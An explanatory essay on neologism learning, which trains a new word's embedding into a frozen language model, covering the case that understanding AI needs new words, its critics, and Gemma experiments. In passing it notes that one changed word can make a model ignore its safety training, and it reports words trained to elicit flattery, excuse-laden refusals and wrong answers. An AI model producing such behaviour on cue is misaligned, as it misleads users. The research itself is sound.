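# Coining new words for machine concepts: neologism learning and its limits

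## How a language model represents words and concepts

Neologism learning is a method for adding a new word to the vocabulary of a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers invent the word, collect examples of how the model should reply when a prompt contains it, and then adjust only the list of numbers that represents the word in the model. They hope that people and models could come to share words for things that no human language has a name for yet.

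In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught a made-up word to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model that anyone can download. They added the request "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap, to ordinary questions and paired each question with a reply of about one sentence. By default, Gemma's answers to such questions average 42.9 sentences. After training, it gave single-sentence replies to a range of questions when the request included the new word. The team had not told the model what the word meant, so they asked it for ten synonyms, one of which looked to them like a plain mistake. According to their blog post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, they wanted to know how far the new word behaved like a real word and how far it was just an on/off flag.

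Whether to trust an answer like that depends on what a word is to a model in the first place.

### From a prompt to the next word

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Their running example is the prompt "So long and thanks for", which the model processes in four stages.

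The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most common English words stay whole, but German words are split more often. Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title by Einstein, including three for *Trägheit* (inertia). The full list of tokens is the model's vocabulary, and each token has a fixed number in it. Gemma 3's vocabulary has 256k entries, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025).

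Next, the model uses each token's number to look up its embedding, the vector (list of numbers) that represents the token at the model's input. The embeddings are the columns of a matrix, $E$, which has $d$ rows and one column for each token in the vocabulary. The lookup can be written as $h_i = E x_i$, where $x_i$ is a list of zeros with a single 1 at the token's number. The $d$ numbers in a column are useful because they place the token relative to others, not because they define it. For example, *sweet* lies near *honey* and *candy*, and further from *fried*. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Distributional Semantics* calls these embeddings "effectively the lexicon of the LLM" (large language model).

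Then come the layers. Gemma 3 4B has 34 of them, and $d$ is 2,560. Each layer takes the vector at every position in the prompt and adds something to it. One part, attention, brings in information from other positions, so that the vector at "for" can pick up something from "thanks". The other part, a small network usually called the MLP, works on each position separately and often supplies stored facts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, write the running total after layer $\ell$ as

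$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the input embedding and each later term is what one layer's attention or MLP contributed. The vectors computed along the way are the model's activations. There are a lot of them even for a short prompt. The study *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) kept only the vector at the last position of each prompt, once at the input and once after every layer, and still had 35 vectors of 2,560 numbers for each of its 85 prompts.

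The formula has a consequence for new words. The embedding is the first term in the sum, so whatever it contains is there for every later layer to respond to. Someone who changes a single embedding changes the material that all 34 layers work on. (A steering vector, the better-known way to push a model toward a concept, goes in further up, among the activations.)

Finally, the model turns the last position's final activation into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities that sum to one. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks a token, say "all", adds it to the end of the prompt and runs the model again, and now "the" gets 0.77. This loop produces every reply one token at a time, whether the reply has one sentence or 43, so a word in the prompt can shorten the reply only by shifting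 these probabilities, including the probability of stopping.

### Training a model, and freezing it

No one sets the numbers in $E$ or in the layers by hand. These numbers, called parameters, start out more or less arbitrary, and training adjusts them. Training feeds the model text and, at each point, compares its prediction with the token that came next. The penalty, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. If the next word was "all", at 0.44, the loss is about 0.82. If it was "that", at 0.08, the loss is about 2.5.

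Gradient descent is the method for bringing the loss down. For each parameter the training program calculates how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly, and then moves the parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. Repeating this update over enough text (more than 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B) makes the model good at prediction. Training also adjusts the embeddings, moving each one toward a position that helps predict the words that tend to surround its token.

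Freezing a model means no longer applying that update to its existing parameters. Neologism learning adds one column to $E$ and updates only that column. The calculation still runs back through every layer to work out how the new column affects the output. In Gemma 3 4B, the column has 2,560 trainable numbers, compared with roughly 3.9 billion fixed ones in the language part of the model, or about one for every 1.5 million.

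Freezing also guarantees that the model computes exactly what it did before on any prompt without the new word, because such a prompt never looks up the new column. Ordinary fine-tuning changes parameters throughout the model and gives no such guarantee. *We Can't Understand AI using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) presents this guarantee as an advantage of the method. So does *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025), which notes that the user can always get the default behaviour back by leaving the word out.

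### The company a word keeps

Neologism learning tries to teach a word by adjusting 2,560 numbers until some example replies become likely. The reason to expect this to work is the distributional hypothesis, the idea that a word's meaning shows in the contexts in which it occurs. Its slogan comes from the British linguist J.R. Firth, who wrote in 1957, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps."

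People learn words this way too. In a draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) imagine a reader who meets the unfamiliar word *ongchoi* in sentences about sautéing it with garlic, serving it over rice, and eating its leaves in salty sauces. The reader has seen spinach, chard and collard greens in similar sentences, and will conclude that ongchoi is a leafy green. That is correct, but more sentences of this kind would not reveal that ongchoi, also called water spinach, is related to morning glory.

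A language model learns every word as that reader learned *ongchoi*, from context alone. Its embedding for *spinach* came from the contexts in which the word appeared, and the layers above have learned to turn embeddings into sensible predictions. A new word therefore needs only its own embedding and a set of contexts to train it on. *Concept Tokens* (2026) describes a procedure much like the ongchoi example. It gathers many definitions of a concept, replaces every mention of the concept with a new token, and trains that token's embedding in a frozen model until the model predicts the definitions well. The single-sentence experiment provided less context, since the new word always appeared in one kind of request and got its meaning from the kind of reply that followed.

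Hewitt and colleagues call the distributional hypothesis the core of their method and cite Firth for a strong form of it, in which a word's contexts define its meaning. Firth might not have recognised this view as his own. Brunila and LaViolette (2022), in *What company do words keep?*, reread his original writings and found that his famous line about the company a word keeps concerned only one "mode" of meaning among several. He wanted linguists to start from the whole situation of speech, including the people and objects present. The American linguist Zellig Harris worked from the text alone. He observed that *oculist* and *eye-doctor* occur in nearly all the same environments, while *oculist* and *lawyer* share only some. The new word in Gemma appears only in text, so the method is much closer to Harris's theory.

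Harris's hypothesis is that words with similar meanings end up in similar contexts. Learning meanings from contexts requires the reverse inference, which can fail. Harris himself pointed out that a person can say "bumped into a pole" after a minor accident or after a chance meeting with an East European. The problem is worse with a new word. A set of one-sentence replies is also a set of short replies, and of replies with no lists or headings, so a vector that represents any of these properties would fit the examples about equally well. *Concept Tokens* treats each definition in its collection as a restriction on what the token can be. More varied contexts leave fewer candidates, though one rarely knows how many remain.

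### Features and their English labels

The process described so far goes from examples to a vector. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained models, mostly work in the other direction. They find something in the activations and try to say what it represents.

Researchers first looked for concepts in individual neurons, each of which is a single position in a layer's list of activations. A neuron would be easy to interpret if its activation were high whenever the text contained "blue" and near zero otherwise, and if raising or lowering it pushed the output toward or away from blue things. Some neurons behave this way, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several concepts with no apparent connection. Researchers therefore turned to directions in the activations, which are patterns across many neurons.

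Such a unit is usually called a feature, but the field uses the word loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and components of a circuit among the things the word can refer to. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) describe a worse ambiguity, which is that "feature" sometimes means a part of the model, such as a direction, and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. The first sense is the useful one for naming things. In this sense, a feature is a direction or unit in a model's activations that responds to some property of the input or shapes the output. Because this definition doesn't specify the property, what a given feature responds to remains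 an open question.

Researchers now extract features in bulk with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. These lists have from 16,384 to 262,144 entries, according to *DECODE* (2026), too many for people to inspect by hand, so researchers usually have another language model label the features. They show it evidence about when a feature is active, and it proposes an English description of what the cases have in common. These descriptions are guesses, and *DECODE* warns that they are often unfaithful to the feature.

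Some features get no good label, and it is hard to know why. The feature may be an artefact. *DECODE* describes pairs of features that divide mathematical terms between them along no discernible line. The labelling model may also have missed a pattern that a person could put in a sentence. Or the feature may follow a regular pattern for which English has no short expression, which is the possibility that motivates new words. Judging features by their labels cannot distinguish this last case from an artefact. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) objects that scoring a feature by its explanation assumes that anything interpretable has a meaning "succinctly expressible in words", and proposes assessing features without writing explanations for them.

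### Concept, word and vector

Whether a nameless feature can represent a concept depends on how one defines a concept, and the literature disagrees. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) works with concepts through their natural-language descriptions. This is practical but excludes concepts that nobody can describe. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts, and add that it need not have a natural human description. Their survey isn't entirely consistent on this point, since about a page later it reserves "feature" for representations of human-interpretable concepts. The broader definition is still preferable, because the narrower one settles in advance whether models have concepts that people lack a word for.

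A concept, the word for it, and the vector that represents it in a model are three different things, and they don't match one to one. The word *bank* has two meanings, a financial institution and the side of a river. It has a single embedding, because the lookup doesn't depend on the sentence, but the activations at its position come to differ as attention brings in information from the neighbouring words. One concept can also have several vectors. Other researchers have found a direction in the activations that moves a model toward or away from refusing a request, but Barez and colleagues caution that the model may also represent refusal elsewhere or in other forms.

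Labels hide the difference between what part of a network tracks and what its name means in English. In 2017 OpenAI reported a unit in one of its networks that followed the sentiment of a text fairly well, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". The unit, the property it tracks and the word "sentiment" are three different things. The property overlaps with what people mean by sentiment, but the name doesn't show how much.

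The researchers' label for Gemma's made-up word is also only approximately right, even though they chose the examples themselves. The word's vector is a list of 2,560 numbers, and they intended it to represent a single-sentence answer. But when they asked Gemma in plain English for a single-sentence answer, the reply lacked the terse tone that the new word produced.

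## The case that understanding AI requires new words

In their position paper, Hewitt and colleagues expect near misses like "single-sentence answer" wherever people describe a language model in ordinary language, and they conclude that people can't understand AI with the words they already have. They ran a few small experiments with the training method, but they say their position doesn't depend on any particular implementation. In their summary for ICML, the machine-learning conference that published the paper in 2025, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim call it an opinion piece, and its case rests on argument.

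### Two sets of concepts

The argument starts from the premise, which the authors don't try to prove, that people and machines conceptualise the world differently. They write $H$ for the set of human concepts and $M$ for the set of machine concepts. The set $H - M$ then contains the human concepts that machines lack, and $M - H$ contains the machine concepts that people lack. The overlap, $M \cap H$, contains the concepts that both have, though the authors expect careful inspection to turn up differences even there. They think a model's notion of sentiment or of high-quality code isn't quite the same as a person's.

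Image recognition offers a simple case. Kim's earlier essay *Been Kim* cites a finding by a University of Tübingen team that neural networks rely more on texture than on shape. In identifying an elephant, for example, they give more weight to its skin than to its outline.

Hewitt and colleagues then treat interpretability as communication. To understand a model, people have to grasp concepts in $M$, and to control it, they have to convey concepts in $H$ to it. People often coin a word when they repeatedly need to talk about something their language has no word for. Hewitt and colleagues want researchers to do this too, coining some words to teach models what people mean and others to teach people what models have learned.

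Kim came to this view gradually. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Been Kim Is Building a Translator for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), she described a way to test whether a model uses concepts that people already have. For example, it could check whether a medical model considers the patient's age, as a doctor would. Such a test can only find concepts that people and the model share, and by 2022 she wanted them to share more. According to AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), she told a machine-learning conference that people and AI would need their own language, probably unlike any human one, and perhaps a separate one for each kind of task. The position paper is more modest, since it only adds words to English.

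Kim changed her mind about testing for familiar concepts after a run of failures. In *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim (2023) recalls methods that highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. In 2018 she and her colleagues scrambled the weights of a trained network, which made its predictions random, yet the highlighted pictures were virtually indistinguishable from the originals. She blames researchers, herself included, for having pretended that $M$ equals $H$. Another possible explanation is that the methods were bad at measuring what they were meant to measure, which she and her colleagues later proved for a large family of them. In that case, the failures are little evidence either way about what concepts a machine has.

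### Move 37

The authors' best-known example of something in $M - H$ comes from Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo won a match against Lee Sedol, a world champion, and its 37th move in the second game, which it also won, astonished expert commentators. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo may have recognised some general pattern on the board that no person had thought of and that people have yet to understand.

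AlphaGo combined neural networks with a search through possible continuations, and a search can find a strong move without any general pattern behind it. We can't tell from one move whether it came from a general pattern or only from the search.

Kim's own accounts of the move also pull in different directions. In the 2022 talk, as AIhub reports it, move 37 had expanded what Go players know. A year later Kim said that players could perhaps account for the move in retrospect, "in pages of details", but didn't know how to generalise it. The later version is more helpful, because it separates explaining one case from having a concept. What players lack, if she is right, is a way to recognise the next position that calls for such a move. They don't lack a name. Everyone calls it "move 37", and ten years of using that name have not supplied the rule. (She and other researchers have since tried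 to teach grandmasters new ideas from the chess program AlphaZero, which is a much better test.)

### What the words are supposed to do

Hewitt and colleagues expect several benefits from new words, the most obvious being brevity. Chess players can discuss each other's games quickly because they share words like *fork* and *pin*. The Dutch have *gezelligheid* for a warm, sociable cosiness, and Koreans have *jeong*, an affection that only grows with time. Kim needed several sentences to explain *jeong* to an English-speaking audience, and thought that really understanding it would also require knowing a good deal about Korean culture.

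Words also tend to have a useful level of abstraction. Nobody has a word for the exact placement of the chairs around a table relative to the speaker, because people would rarely need it. *Thing* applies to almost everything, so it conveys almost nothing. Successful words fall in between, with *doomscroll* toward the precise end and *vibe* toward the vague one. On this argument, descriptions of AI span the same range. A full account of a network's mechanism is like the word for the chairs, while a benchmark score is closer to *thing* because it records only the result. Words for a model's concepts would fall in between.

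This attractive picture depends on a selection process that newly trained words haven't been through. *Doomscroll* is at a useful level because many people tried it, found it handy and kept it, while they dropped thousands of other coinages. For a trained neologism, researchers choose the examples, and gradient descent fits a vector to whatever the examples share, which could be as narrow as the chairs. The benefit would come only after a community had used many of these words for a while and dropped most of them.

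The next two benefits are easier to check. A new word can combine with ordinary ones, as *house* does in *houseboat* and *courthouse*, and a user can control the model by using the word in a prompt. Suppose $good_M$ stands for whatever a model counts as a good answer, and these answers match human taste except that they run long. A user could then ask for a short $good_M$ answer.

Finally, the authors think new words would protect researchers from seeing what they hope to see. They argue that a label like $sentiment_M$ for OpenAI's "sentiment neuron" would have reminded everyone that the match is only partial. Only experiments on people can settle this claim about researchers' psychology. The proposed label also offers limited protection, because it still contains the English word.

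### Whether scale closes the gap

Hewitt and colleagues answer four opposing views. The first is that nobody needs to do anything because the gap is closing. On this view, models that could barely write a paragraph a few years ago now write poetry and code, so $M \cap H$ has grown quickly, and larger models will close the rest of the gap. Hewitt and colleagues reply that models still fail in ways people can't reason about, such as when changing one meaningless word in a prompt gets a model to ignore its safety training. They add that machines are on the way to superhuman performance, which will widen the gap.

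The second half of that reply moves from a claim about abilities to a claim about concepts. Superhuman results make it more likely that a system has unfamiliar concepts, but they don't prove it. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but has no concept that its owner lacks. An AI system might likewise beat experts through speed, memory or a longer search, using ideas that the experts would recognise.

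Measurements of convergence are a better guide, though many of them compare models with other models. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks represent the world more and more alike as they grow, even when one handles images and another text. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the usual similarity scores rise with size even for unrelated networks, because longer activation vectors raise the score produced by chance and extra layers give more pairs to search for a good match. To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled how items in one network were paired with items in the other, and counted only similarity above the shuffled scores.

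After the correction, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared. Networks still agreed on neighbourhoods, meaning which items lie near which. Chance explains little of that agreement. If one lists the $k$ nearest neighbours of each of $n$ items in two unrelated networks, the expected overlap is

$$\frac{k}{n-1}$$

or 1% for ten neighbours among 1,001 items. The dispute continues, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) traces much of it to researchers using different criteria of agreement.

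Models could agree perfectly with one another and still differ from people, however. Comparisons with people give a mixed picture:

- Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, took 1,049 items that psychologists had sorted into 34 categories in the 1970s. More than 40 models recovered the categories well above chance. Most did poorly on typicality, the sense in which an orange is a better example of a fruit than a squash is, with correlations under 0.2. Size was not decisive, since a model with 340 million parameters matched the human categories as well as some a hundred times larger.
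- Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, had 20 people and five models rate 766 words on ten dimensions, and compared the ratings with brain recordings of a storyteller and her or his listeners. Larger models came closer to people. The biggest remaining gaps were in animacy, emotion and socialness.
- Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, asked 21 models what comes to mind for abstract nouns such as *justice*, and sorted the answers into types. Models gave more word associations than people do and fewer feelings. The best correlation with people was 0.37, against about 0.97 between two groups of people, and larger models did no better.

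In the third study, when Chlapanis and colleagues instead asked the same models to rate nouns on 14 named dimensions, such as emotion or morality, the best model reached 0.76 against a human ceiling of about 0.89, and this time larger models did better. Models seem to be able to predict how people would rate a word when given a named scale, but they don't use this ability in the same way without one.

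On the other side, *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* reports that, of the accounts it compared, those built on language models best matched people's judgements of similarity. Language models therefore capture much of the structure of human concepts, and scaling them up adds some of the rest. Even the frontier models of early 2026 that Chlapanis and colleagues tested did not capture all of it, and the evidence so far favours Hewitt and colleagues. But these studies found the differences in everyday words that people and models both use. None of them looked for a concept in $M - H$, and a slightly different understanding of *justice* is not an obvious reason to invent a word.

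### Descriptions instead of words

The second opposing view is that existing English words are enough. People don't coin a word every time they learn something, and often they combine words they have into a longer description. Hewitt and colleagues mostly agree that a description in natural language may be possible for any concept. They object only that it could be long and cumbersome, like having to describe a house every time one wanted to mention it.

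The reply gives a good reason to want new words, but it supports a weaker claim than the paper's title, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. It supports something closer to "we could, but it would be tedious". The later blog post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* returns to the stronger claim that human languages as they exist are inadequate for understanding AI.

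A difference in concepts doesn't by itself call for a new word. Physicists took *force* and *work* from everyday speech and gave them exact definitions, and mathematicians did the same with *group*. If small differences were enough, everyone would need a private vocabulary, since no two people mean exactly the same thing by *sentiment*. Proponents of new words would answer that machines differ from us more, and in ways we can't guess. That may be so, and readers do tend to slip back to the old meaning of a redefined word. But the choice between a new word and a new definition then depends on which mistakes each is likely to cause.

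The case for new words is stronger when people are instructing models than when models are conveying concepts to people. A person can tell a model exactly what a word means and still not get the behaviour, as happened when a Gemma model was asked in plain English for answers of a given length. In such cases, training the model on a new word can be useful even if everyone agrees on the definition.

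*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of concepts in $M - H$. People could learn some of them with effort or a good explanation. Others, if they exist, are "alien concepts", which affect what the model does but which nobody can translate into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that few or none of the important concepts are alien. They give no argument for this, but call for someone to prove or refute it.

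When a researcher trains a word for a machine concept that can be described in English, the word is an abbreviation. If people can't understand the concept at all, the word lets them refer to it but doesn't help them understand it. The interesting cases are concepts that nobody can describe but a person could learn from examples, much as children learn what counts as a joke. Nobody knows how many of these there are, but a name for one would be more than an abbreviation, because no existing phrase expresses the concept.

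A later method from the same researchers for checking a word's meaning makes it harder to argue that understanding AI requires new words. The model describes the trained word in English, and the description is put in a prompt to see whether it produces the same behaviour. Whenever it does, existing English words could already express the concept, though the trained word may have been needed to find them.

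### Circuits, worms and atoms

The remaining two views come from researchers who want more detail. Some hope for a complete map of a model's circuits, the groups of connected parts that carry out particular functions. Others hold that the ideal explanation abstracts away as little as possible. Hewitt and colleagues reply to the first group that the mapping won't keep up with the size of models, and that even a complete map may not help. Biologists have charted every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still don't understand the worm in any meaningful sense.

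The comparison with the worm is shaky because a wiring diagram leaves out much of how the connections behave, whereas researchers with an open model can read every parameter, record every activation and rerun the model as often as they like. The paper has a better argument elsewhere. People already have an exact account of what any model with public parameters computes, but no one regards that as understanding the model, so a lack of exactness can't be the problem.

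One reply to the purists is to ask which level of detail is right. A model could be explained in terms of its layers, circuits, single units, program, silicon or atoms, though everyone would agree that using atoms is absurd. Ayonrinde and Jaburi raise a related worry from physics, where it isn't generally known whether the laws of thermodynamics follow from those of particles. Similarly, someone with a perfect low-level account of a model might still be unable to answer a question about its behaviour.

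This shows that people need some abstraction, but not that a single word is the right amount. It also does little to weaken the case for mapping circuits, because researchers already abstract when they write down what each circuit does. They need labels to do that, and English may not have a short one for some parts of the network. A researcher could reasonably want both the map and the new words.

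### From a name to an understanding

Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge the largest gap in their case. People can't refer to machine concepts concisely and don't understand them, they write, and new words solve only the first problem. For the second, they borrow an idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn best what they can't yet grasp alone but can with help. A good new word should name a concept of that kind.

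They use a looser test, under which a word succeeds if people can communicate something useful with it, for example by getting the answers they want. A person could pass this test without knowing what the word means. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a stricter test for discoveries made by AI. Scientists taught by the system must then be able to solve problems, make predictions or design experiments that they couldn't before.

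*Position* (Ayonrinde, 2025) also treats interpretability as communication in both directions, but it focuses from the start on teaching people new concepts, either before giving the explanation or through a Socratic dialogue. A coined word could help in such a lesson, but the person would learn the concept from the lesson itself.

A new word also may not name anything real. The Ideas Letter's *Reify This* recalls Stephen Jay Gould's criticism of psychologists who reduced many test scores to one statistical factor and treated it as a real thing called intelligence. The same arithmetic will produce a factor from any data, including data on oak trees, boat speeds and cat whiskers. Similarly, gradient descent will fit a vector to a set of replies picked at random.

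Even a perfect dictionary of a model's concepts would leave out much of what people want to know. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the philosopher David Chalmers, separates the concepts a system uses from its attitudes, such as beliefs and desires. Finding that a model has the concept of an election doesn't show who it expects to win.

Kim has since made new words part of a larger plan in which the model teaches people. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, imagine a chess program built on a language model that introduces a strong player to a superhuman idea, which they call super_chess_37. The program works out what the player already understands, sets puzzles just beyond it and answers questions. This is a much better account of how a name could lead to understanding, because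 the name only labels an idea that the program and the player keep discussing. However, the approach depends on the model's cooperation. For models that may be deceiving people, and for high-stakes safety work generally, Kim and colleagues think that inspecting the model's internals may be the better choice.

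## How a new word is trained into a frozen model

The words that researchers have trained so far stand for much simpler concepts than super_chess_37 does. Most mean something like "in one sentence" or "with plenty of flattery", so it is easy to check whether the training worked. Hewitt and colleagues, who presented their training method at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, have described it in the most detail.

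### From a new token to a trained column

The first step is to add a token that no existing text contains to the model's vocabulary. Hewitt and colleagues mark theirs with a tilde, as in ~short, but the label is only for the experimenters. The model gets a new token number and a new column in its embedding matrix, and nothing ties that column to the English word *short*. The set of tokens the model can output stays the same, so it can read the new word but can't produce it.

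Hewitt and colleagues set the new column's initial values by copying those of an ordinary word unrelated to the concept. They used *accurate* for their three words about length and *single* for four others. If they had started from *brief*, they couldn't have told how much of an answer's shortness came from training and how much from the starting word.

The word must therefore get all of its meaning from the training examples. The team took questions from LIMA, a public collection of varied questions with carefully selected answers, and added a request to each one. "How do I get promoted?" became "How do I get promoted? Give me a ~c answer", where ~c is the word being trained. They paired each prompt with a chosen reply, which has the property the word should stand for, and a rejected reply, which lacks it and is usually what the model would have written by default.

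A stronger model wrote the chosen replies, following plain English instructions such as to be as concise as possible, or to refuse and make up an excuse. The instruction for the single-sentence word was several lines long and included the promise of a $5,000 tip, but the replies still averaged 1.2 sentences. The team left these instructions out of the training data, so each of Gemma's training examples contains only a request with an unfamiliar word in it, followed by a reply.

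Gradient descent then adjusts the new column and nothing else:

$$\min_{E_c} \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)\right]$$

Here $E_c$ is the new column, $x$ is a prompt, $y_c$ and $y_r$ are its chosen and rejected replies, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, which the program averages over the set of examples $\mathcal{D}$. With so few numbers to train, the steps can be large. Hewitt and colleagues chose a step size of 0.02, far larger than usual, for the experiments in their position paper.

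The idea of training a single word into a frozen model came from image generation. In 2022 Rinon Gal and colleagues introduced textual inversion, which adds a made-up word to a frozen text-to-image model. Using three to five pictures of something, such as a particular toy, it trains only that word's embedding until the model can produce the toy from the word. A user can then ask for the toy in a painting or on a beach. Gal and colleagues initialized the embedding with that of a rough description such as "sculpture", because they wanted a good likeness and had no reason to avoid starting close to the target. Neologism learning is also closely related to the soft prompt, a sequence of trained vectors that engineers put in front of a model's input, but people write a neologism into their own sentences.

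### The loss, term by term

The simplest loss for this job is the ordinary training loss, applied to the chosen reply. It makes no use of the rejected reply. Hewitt and colleagues got better results from APO-up, which tracks how the probability of each reply changes during training:

$$a = \log \frac{P_{\text{now}}(\text{chosen})}{P_{\text{start}}(\text{chosen})} \qquad b = \log \frac{P_{\text{now}}(\text{rejected})}{P_{\text{start}}(\text{rejected})}$$

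$P_{\text{now}}$ is the probability that the model currently gives to a reply after its prompt, and $P_{\text{start}}$ is the probability it gave before training. So $a$ is how much the log-probability of the chosen reply has risen, and $b$ is the same for the rejected reply.

The loss has two terms. In both, the function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant, which the position paper sets to 0.2:

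$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta (a - b)\big) - \log \sigma(\beta a)$$

The term with $a - b$ is the whole loss in direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way of training models on pairs of better and worse replies. It shrinks as the chosen reply becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. The term with $a$ alone is the anchor, and it shrinks only if the chosen reply becomes more probable than it was. Both terms flatten out, so further training on an example that already fits reduces the loss very little.

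The anchor is needed because the DPO term can fall even when the model becomes less likely to give the chosen reply. If the log-probability of the chosen reply rises by 10 and that of the rejected reply falls by 10, the DPO term drops from 0.69 to 0.02. It drops by the same amount if the chosen reply falls by 10 and the rejected one by 30, but the model is then less likely to give either reply and could write anything instead. Hewitt and colleagues saw this in early experiments, where both replies lost probability and the generated text deteriorated. The anchor distinguishes the two cases because it is 0.13 in the first and 2.13 in the second.

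The preprints of both papers write out $a - b$ as the log of the ratio between the two replies' probabilities now plus the log of the same ratio before training. The plus sign must be a slip. The position paper describes the ratio of chosen to rejected as relative to the original ratio, which requires a minus, and Park and colleagues wrote a minus when they reused the loss. The sign matters to anyone who copies the formula into code. Because the original ratio is a constant, the wrong sign doesn't change which way the DPO term pushes, but it does change how hard it pushes, and therefore how much it counts against the anchor. The probability of a one-sentence reply is a product of far fewer token probabilities than that of a 43-sentence reply, so its log-probability can easily start 100 units higher. With the plus sign and $\beta = 0.2$, the number inside $\sigma$ would then start at 40 instead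 of 0, and the DPO term would be practically zero before any training.

Training can be short. With the minus sign, each term of the loss starts at 0.69 and the total at 1.39. In the position paper's experiments, the team stopped once the loss had fallen by 0.2.

### Seven words for Gemma

For the main experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained seven words on Gemma-3-4B-IT. They took 700 LIMA questions and sampled each three times, for 2,100 training examples per word, and tested on 100 other questions. They scored the results by what Park and colleagues later called gap closure:

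$$\text{gap closure} = \frac{\text{score with the new word} - \text{default score}}{\text{score of the training examples} - \text{default score}}$$

A new word scores 0% if it leaves the model's average unchanged and 100% if it moves that average to match the training examples. For example, Gemma's default answers averaged 778 words, and the training examples for long answers averaged 1,512. With the new word, Gemma's answers averaged 1,046 words, a score of about 36.5%, which Hewitt and colleagues give as 36% in one place and 37% in another.

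| Concept | Measure | Default | Training examples | With the new word | Gap closure | Gap closure with plain likelihood loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | words | 778 | 1,512 | 1,046 | 36% | 4% |
| Short answers | words | 787 | 90 | 54 | 105% | 103% |
| One sentence | sentences | 42.9 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 98% | 99% |
| Using "like" a lot | share of words | 0.3% | 9.0% | 9.3% | 103% | 30% |
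| Flattery | rating, 1–10 | 1.6 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 103% | 65% |
| Refusal | rating, 1–10 | 1.3 | 9.1 | 8.7 | 95% | 79% |
| Wrong answers | rating, 1–10 | 1.3 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 103% | 110% |
| Average | | | | | 92% | 70% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger Google model, gave the ratings on a scale of 1 to 10. Six of the seven words worked very well on this measure, which is impressive for 2,560 trained numbers.

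The measure is lenient, though. The single-sentence word closed 98% of the gap even though the answers still averaged 1.9 sentences, because the default was so much longer. Either many answers broke the rule or a few broke it badly. Scores above 100% mean that the model went past the examples, and answers of 54 words aren't obviously a better rendering of "short" than the examples' 90. Overshooting on one word could also offset failure on another in the average, but the effect is small here, since capping every score at 100% only lowers the average from 92% to 90%. A bigger limitation is that these numbers don't measure whether a short answer is good.

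Long answers were the clear failure. Gemma may struggle to write 1,500 words, in which case no single embedding could make it do so. Prompting Gemma with a long paragraph of English demanding overwhelming detail closed only 39% of the gap, which suggests the same explanation.

### What the training choices contribute

The last column of the table shows the results with the plain likelihood loss. It did just as well for short answers, single sentences and wrong answers, but much worse for the other four. One possible explanation is that a reply full of "like" shares most of its words with any other reply to the same question. A loss computed only on the chosen reply depends mostly on those shared words, whereas comparing it with a rejected reply picks out the difference. Short replies may differ enough from the default that the comparison isn't needed.

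The team also noticed that training could make a new embedding unusually long, in the sense of the vector's length or norm, and worried that such a vector might behave oddly elsewhere in the model. They tried adding a hinge penalty to the loss:

$$0.1 \times \max(\lVert E_c \rVert - 1,\; 0)$$

The hinge penalty is zero while the norm is at most 1 and grows steadily above that. It was tested on the five words unrelated to answer length, with training that used ten phrasings of the request plus six negated ones and generally ran ten times as long. Gap closure on the original request averaged 94% without the penalty and 106% with it. Nearly all of that gain came from the "like" word, which rose from 62% to 116%.

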